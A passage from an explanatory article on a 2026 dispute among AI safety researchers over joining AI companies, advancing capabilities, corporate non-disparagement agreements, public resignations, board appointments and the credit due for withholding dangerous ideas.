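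Ngo chose the second way because he doesn't think he can do the count. He proposed that the field should assume by default that anyone who appeals to a hard-to-judge counterfactual is rationalising. He would make an exception for people who have shown enough integrity that others could be confident they would blow the whistle on a badly behaved employer. Lukas preferred a community in which people earnestly try to work out the effects of their choices, even if they sometimes fool themselves. He thought norms strict enough to prevent this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies. Ngo answered that people whose strategy has failed should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas thinks the field's work does considerably more good than harm, so he would see their leaving as a loss.

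Ngo's rule might have protected people from Altman's use of the overhang argument. But Ngo's own charge, that people produced the opposite of what they wanted, is hard to make without saying what would have happened if they had stayed out of it.

A commenter called Tom made a narrower charge. He thought it very unclear whether the field had set back its goals overall. But in his account, its members had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, and then many of them mostly advanced capabilities and began to say that putting people who worried about AI into powerful positions would make up for it. Tom thought this change of plan should make people trust them somewhat less, even if the new plan works. He found it more suspicious than an effective altruist's switch from factory farming to biosecurity, because the field's members were proposing to empower themselves.

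Ngo agreed with Tom. Another commenter objected to the word "pessimise", arguing that it should mean leaving a goal worse off than if you had done nothing. Otherwise, they said, one could accuse effective altruists of pessimising animal welfare just because some of them went to work on AI. Tom's side conceded that the field as a whole had probably not made alignment worse in that sense, but argued that it was fairer to compare what the field did with obvious alternatives, such as refusing to do capabilities work.

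It is also unclear how much the aim changed. MIRI's plan for one decisive act would have given a small group enormous power. The person who objected to "pessimise" guessed that Anthropic's founders had always told supporters they were ethical people worth empowering, and that the emphasis had moved from being involved in AI development to winning the race. Tom's charge is still the easiest to test, because anyone can compare what people said at different times. Anthropic's public position did change in this way between 2023, when it said it didn't want to speed up capabilities, and 2026, when it rejected the idea of doing safety work from second place.

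### Honest disagreement and simpler explanations

In a long reply to Ngo, one commenter argued that motivated reasoning explains much less than Ngo thinks. The commenter accepted that alignment researchers had sped up AI, but thought they had started from very different assumptions in a field where little is settled. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work of solving alignment could reasonably support a project that advances capabilities more than alignment today, because the stronger systems would make up the difference later. The commenter also distinguished people who mainly want to raise the odds that humanity survives from people who mainly want the future to be wonderful if it does. The second goal makes speeding up AI look less harmful, and the commenter thought it was more common among effective altruists than on LessWrong.

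Others gave simpler explanations. One reader thought capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so people who worked on both were bound to make more progress on capabilities. A second thought many people in AI safety are fundamentally excited by AI. LessWrong grew out of a community that hoped superintelligence would cure death, and people with that background tend to be delighted by an impressive new model before they worry about it. The same reader contrasted them with AI ethics researchers, who mostly don't like AI and don't accidentally advance it. A third thought competitive fields promote people who seek power, so the behaviour of those at the top is a poor guide to everyone else.

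Ngo could answer that motives influence which assumptions people find plausible. Believing that ordinary machine learning will solve alignment is convenient for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company. But people have made the same argument against theorists, whose beliefs let them take a pleasant research job at a non-profit and avoid competing with the best machine-learning engineers. If both beliefs are convenient, we can't use that to decide which is wrong.

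One sign of good faith is that someone held a view before they benefited from it. Christiano says he had held the views behind his RLHF work since 2015, about two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. This suggests his disagreement is honest, at least about the research. It doesn't explain why he kept quiet about OpenAI's decision to scale up its models, a decision Ngo understands he opposed.

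### From silence to open criticism

Ngo can name only a handful of discussions before ChatGPT in which people in the field seriously questioned the AI companies. There were a few others. In 2021, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why readers weren't "freaking out" about OpenAI and listed steps they could take if they were. One was to persuade other AI organisations not to hire anyone still doing non-safety work at OpenAI after January 2022. The writer stressed that this was a question, not a recommendation.

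A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 said that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say, and that they also had conflicts of interest, as the researcher did after moving to a competitor.

DeepMind also managed what its staff said, according to a comment on *What just happened?* by someone who worked in its communications and policy department from 2018. The department guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science fiction, say that DeepMind would make its AI safe by design, and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Controversy led to a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring afterwards. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal campaigning. The commenter blamed middle managers who didn't know that AGI was plausible, and said the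 resistance hadn't come from the top. The commenter added that they were still too well trained in caution to say much more.

In mid-2024, after news that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements and keep them secret. He said he was relying on private information. An Anthropic co-founder then acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

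Flattery and fear may explain much of the silence, as Ngo says, but these accounts suggest that much of it resulted from ordinary corporate control. His criticism is still reasonable when applied to senior people, who had more freedom to object and whose silence mattered more.

The tone changed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment and that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Habryka argued publicly with Christiano about RLHF in January 2023. Soon afterwards Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, closed the shared offices it ran for people in the field. Habryka explained why in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Lightcone had been helping almost everyone around it to grow, and he no longer saw the growth of the AI safety community as obviously good. He thought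 it likely enough that building things in this field was "harmful for the world" that he couldn't justify the effort and money.

### Two social circles

By 2026, working at an AI company could help or harm a person's reputation, depending on whom they knew. In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader complained that the field respects people who joined the companies early more than people who stayed away. The reader's example was Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for his work on agent foundations, who is rarely invited to speak.

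Habryka was surprised. He admitted that he lives in a bubble, but said that among the people around him, a job at an AI company, especially on capabilities, is "a pretty big hit to your reputation". He is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to his private events than to invite former AI company employees. Another person from the same circle said they had made a concerted effort not to be close to anyone who works at an AI company or has worked on capabilities at one.

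The reader then searched YouTube for Ngo and Garrabrant and found many videos of Ngo but only a few talks by Garrabrant. The number of videos depends on researchers' willingness to speak publicly as well as on how respected they are. Gao, who also barely appears, said he has turned down many opportunities. Someone else listed Yudkowsky, Soares and the pseudonymous writer Gwern among people who get plenty of attention despite never having worked for an AI company.

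Another commenter reconciled the two impressions by distinguishing two groups, and each side was probably right about the one it knew. In the circle around Lightcone and MIRI, the commenter said, people assume that working for an AI company is bad unless you can give a very good reason. In the wider, more professional world of effective altruism, company employees seem to be the experts and have a lot of money, so it would be strange if they didn't have high status.

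Ngo puts much of the second world in what he calls the Constellation cluster, after a shared research centre in Berkeley. He doubts that anyone could get it to pursue a strange and risky plan, such as campaigning hard for a pause, because its members habitually look for small improvements. One reader disagreed, saying that Daniel Kokotajlo and perhaps ten others had enough influence there to try. Gao thought he would get useful advice at Constellation if he had an unusual idea. The two circles overlap and neither has a membership list, so they are not parties in a formal split.

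### Resigning from Anthropic and joining OpenAI's board

In August 2026, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to compete at the frontier. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

People on LessWrong then argued about whether others should follow him. One user titled a post with a plea to employees not to resign in protest. In another discussion, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a commenter thought Coxon's public exit had probably been more useful than staying, taking a principled approach and telling only his colleagues. A second commenter warned that not everyone could expect the same coverage. The *Wall Street Journal* had written about Coxon, but the commenter said newspapers need time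 to prepare such articles, so he had to find an interested journalist first and time his announcement to the article's publication. The commenter advised anyone else planning to quit to arrange the publicity beforehand.

The main argument for staying is that otherwise people who don't fear AI will build it. The employees' open letter of July gives this argument some support, because it would have carried less weight if the signatories had already quit.

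Marks, who stayed, doubts part of this argument. He thinks joining an AI company to put political pressure on it is now a weak plan, because employees will lose influence as AI takes over more of the research and because Anthropic already has many capabilities researchers who care about safety. He has found its leaders generally responsive to good arguments, but he warned that if they had tricked him about this, they would probably trick newcomers too. He also thinks people trying to improve the world could almost always do better than speeding up their favourite AI company, and that many would do more good at outside research groups or government institutes.

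The argument over Christiano was more personal. By 10 September he had announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit, and he explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the company's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. According to the announcement, Christiano, as a senior technical advisor, would recuse himself from some matters.

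Ngo replied that he was "sad and disappointed". He said ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with little integrity. He interpreted the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly in public about AI companies. He also thought Christiano's worldview had been the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy, so it was most reasonable to cut ties with Constellation as well.

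Karnofsky also had a seat on the body that controls OpenAI, and it is hard to name a decision that he changed. This weakens the possible defense that a careful person belongs in such a seat. Ngo is right to worry that a director will be discreet, and Christiano's earlier silence gives him a reason. But discretion matters less if the director stops something, and nobody could know in September whether Christiano would. The advice about Constellation goes much further, because people who followed it would leave a group over the choice of one man who has influenced it.

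### Whether "hostile" is the right word

Some former colleagues now avoid one another, and the accusations are serious, but the field as a whole is not well described as "hostile". Marks and Ngo disagree on nearly every major point in the dispute, and Marks leads a team at a company Ngo condemns. Yet Marks apologised for his "rude pot shots" at Ngo's ideas about science. When Ngo worried that his own tone had been too strident, Marks said it hadn't, thanked him for his patience and agreed to meet in person. Marks also said he avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for any group because he wants readers to take his technical claims at face value.

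Ngo withdrew an accusation against Amodei when commenters gave him contrary evidence, and Christiano corrected a published account of his own views by speaking to Ngo. In August, Ngo said he was spending time with people in the Constellation cluster who seemed open to changing their minds. A few weeks later he was urging people to leave the cluster, so relations were getting worse, but he had been criticising people there while still talking to them.

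Ngo has lost a job offer through a different disagreement within the field. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that an organisation called Resolution offered him a research post after he had informal chats with three people, including Irving. Resolution then withdrew the offer because it feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. Ngo had no trouble getting an informal conversation with Irving, though he criticises Irving's work at OpenAI and DeepMind by name.

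### What the critics want instead, and its price

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public discussions of what happened, and to decide whom to work for and fund partly by how sincerely people take part. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to run one. He says he singles out alignment researchers because they think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of their size, which gives him some hope that they will learn from their mistakes.

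Ngo also suggests that individuals choose as if many others will choose the same way, since others may copy them or be reasoning as they do. He says they should publicly state the beliefs their plans depend on and admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's employees and supporters could have responded when the company began advancing them.

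The first rule doesn't always lead to the conclusion Ngo wants. One of his critics imagined everyone who fears AI leaving the companies, and thought the result would be worse. Lukas and others also doubt integrity as a standard, because people disagree about what it demands. Some think it only forbids lying, while others think it requires volunteering every important fact, so a person can choose whichever version suits them. Defenders of rules answer that members of a community find agreed rules harder to bend than forecasts, which they can revise when offered a better job.

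Ngo's third standard is a willingness to give up money, prestige or power. One of his examples is MIRI, which adopted a policy in 2018 of not publishing its research by default, partly because it feared that its results would help people build more capable AI. Marks thinks such secrecy holds science back. Other researchers can't check or build on work they haven't seen, and donors can't easily tell whether it is any good. Outsiders also can't tell whether a group is withholding a breakthrough or has nothing to withhold.

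Another example is Janus's silence about chain-of-thought prompting. Ngo finds it notable that the people who make such sacrifices are outsiders with few resources. Gao, who had urged the same restraint at EleutherAI, told Ngo that Janus's silence isn't great evidence for his position, since it may have made no difference.

Jan Kulveit objected that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if his group in Prague had pursued the ideas it kept to itself in 2023, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since the start of 2026. Ngo praises Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and speaking out. Kulveit also argued that a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined, but then hardly anyone would have listened to him, and Ngo wouldn't be using him as an example.

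A commenter called John thought Kulveit had lost sight of what was at stake. John wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. Kulveit says he knows perhaps tens of people who can reason this way and stay sensible. He thinks most people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems fine or even helpful, so they don't consciously accept money to do harm, and that intelligent people just find better excuses. He would therefore change the incentives instead of relying on people to make sacrifices.

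Nobody has found an easy way to give researchers credit for holding back dangerous ideas. One reader suggested that they could publish a cryptographic hash of a withheld idea, a short code that reveals nothing but would later prove they had it. Another had considered this and given up, because showing that the idea was any good would mean writing it up properly and perhaps running experiments, which is a lot of work for an idea the researcher has decided not to pursue. A third thought it more practical to blame people for harmful work than to credit them for restraint, since anyone can claim to have held something back.

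Ngo proposes starting with a small group that notices refusals and rejected job offers. He thinks such a group will achieve more in the long run, even if it loses everyone who needs status to keep going. He concedes that Ben Hoffman's experience counts against this view. Hoffman warned about OpenAI in 2017, and the wider field took little notice. Jaan Tallinn later gave money to some of Hoffman's collaborators in recognition of their contributions, but not to Hoffman.
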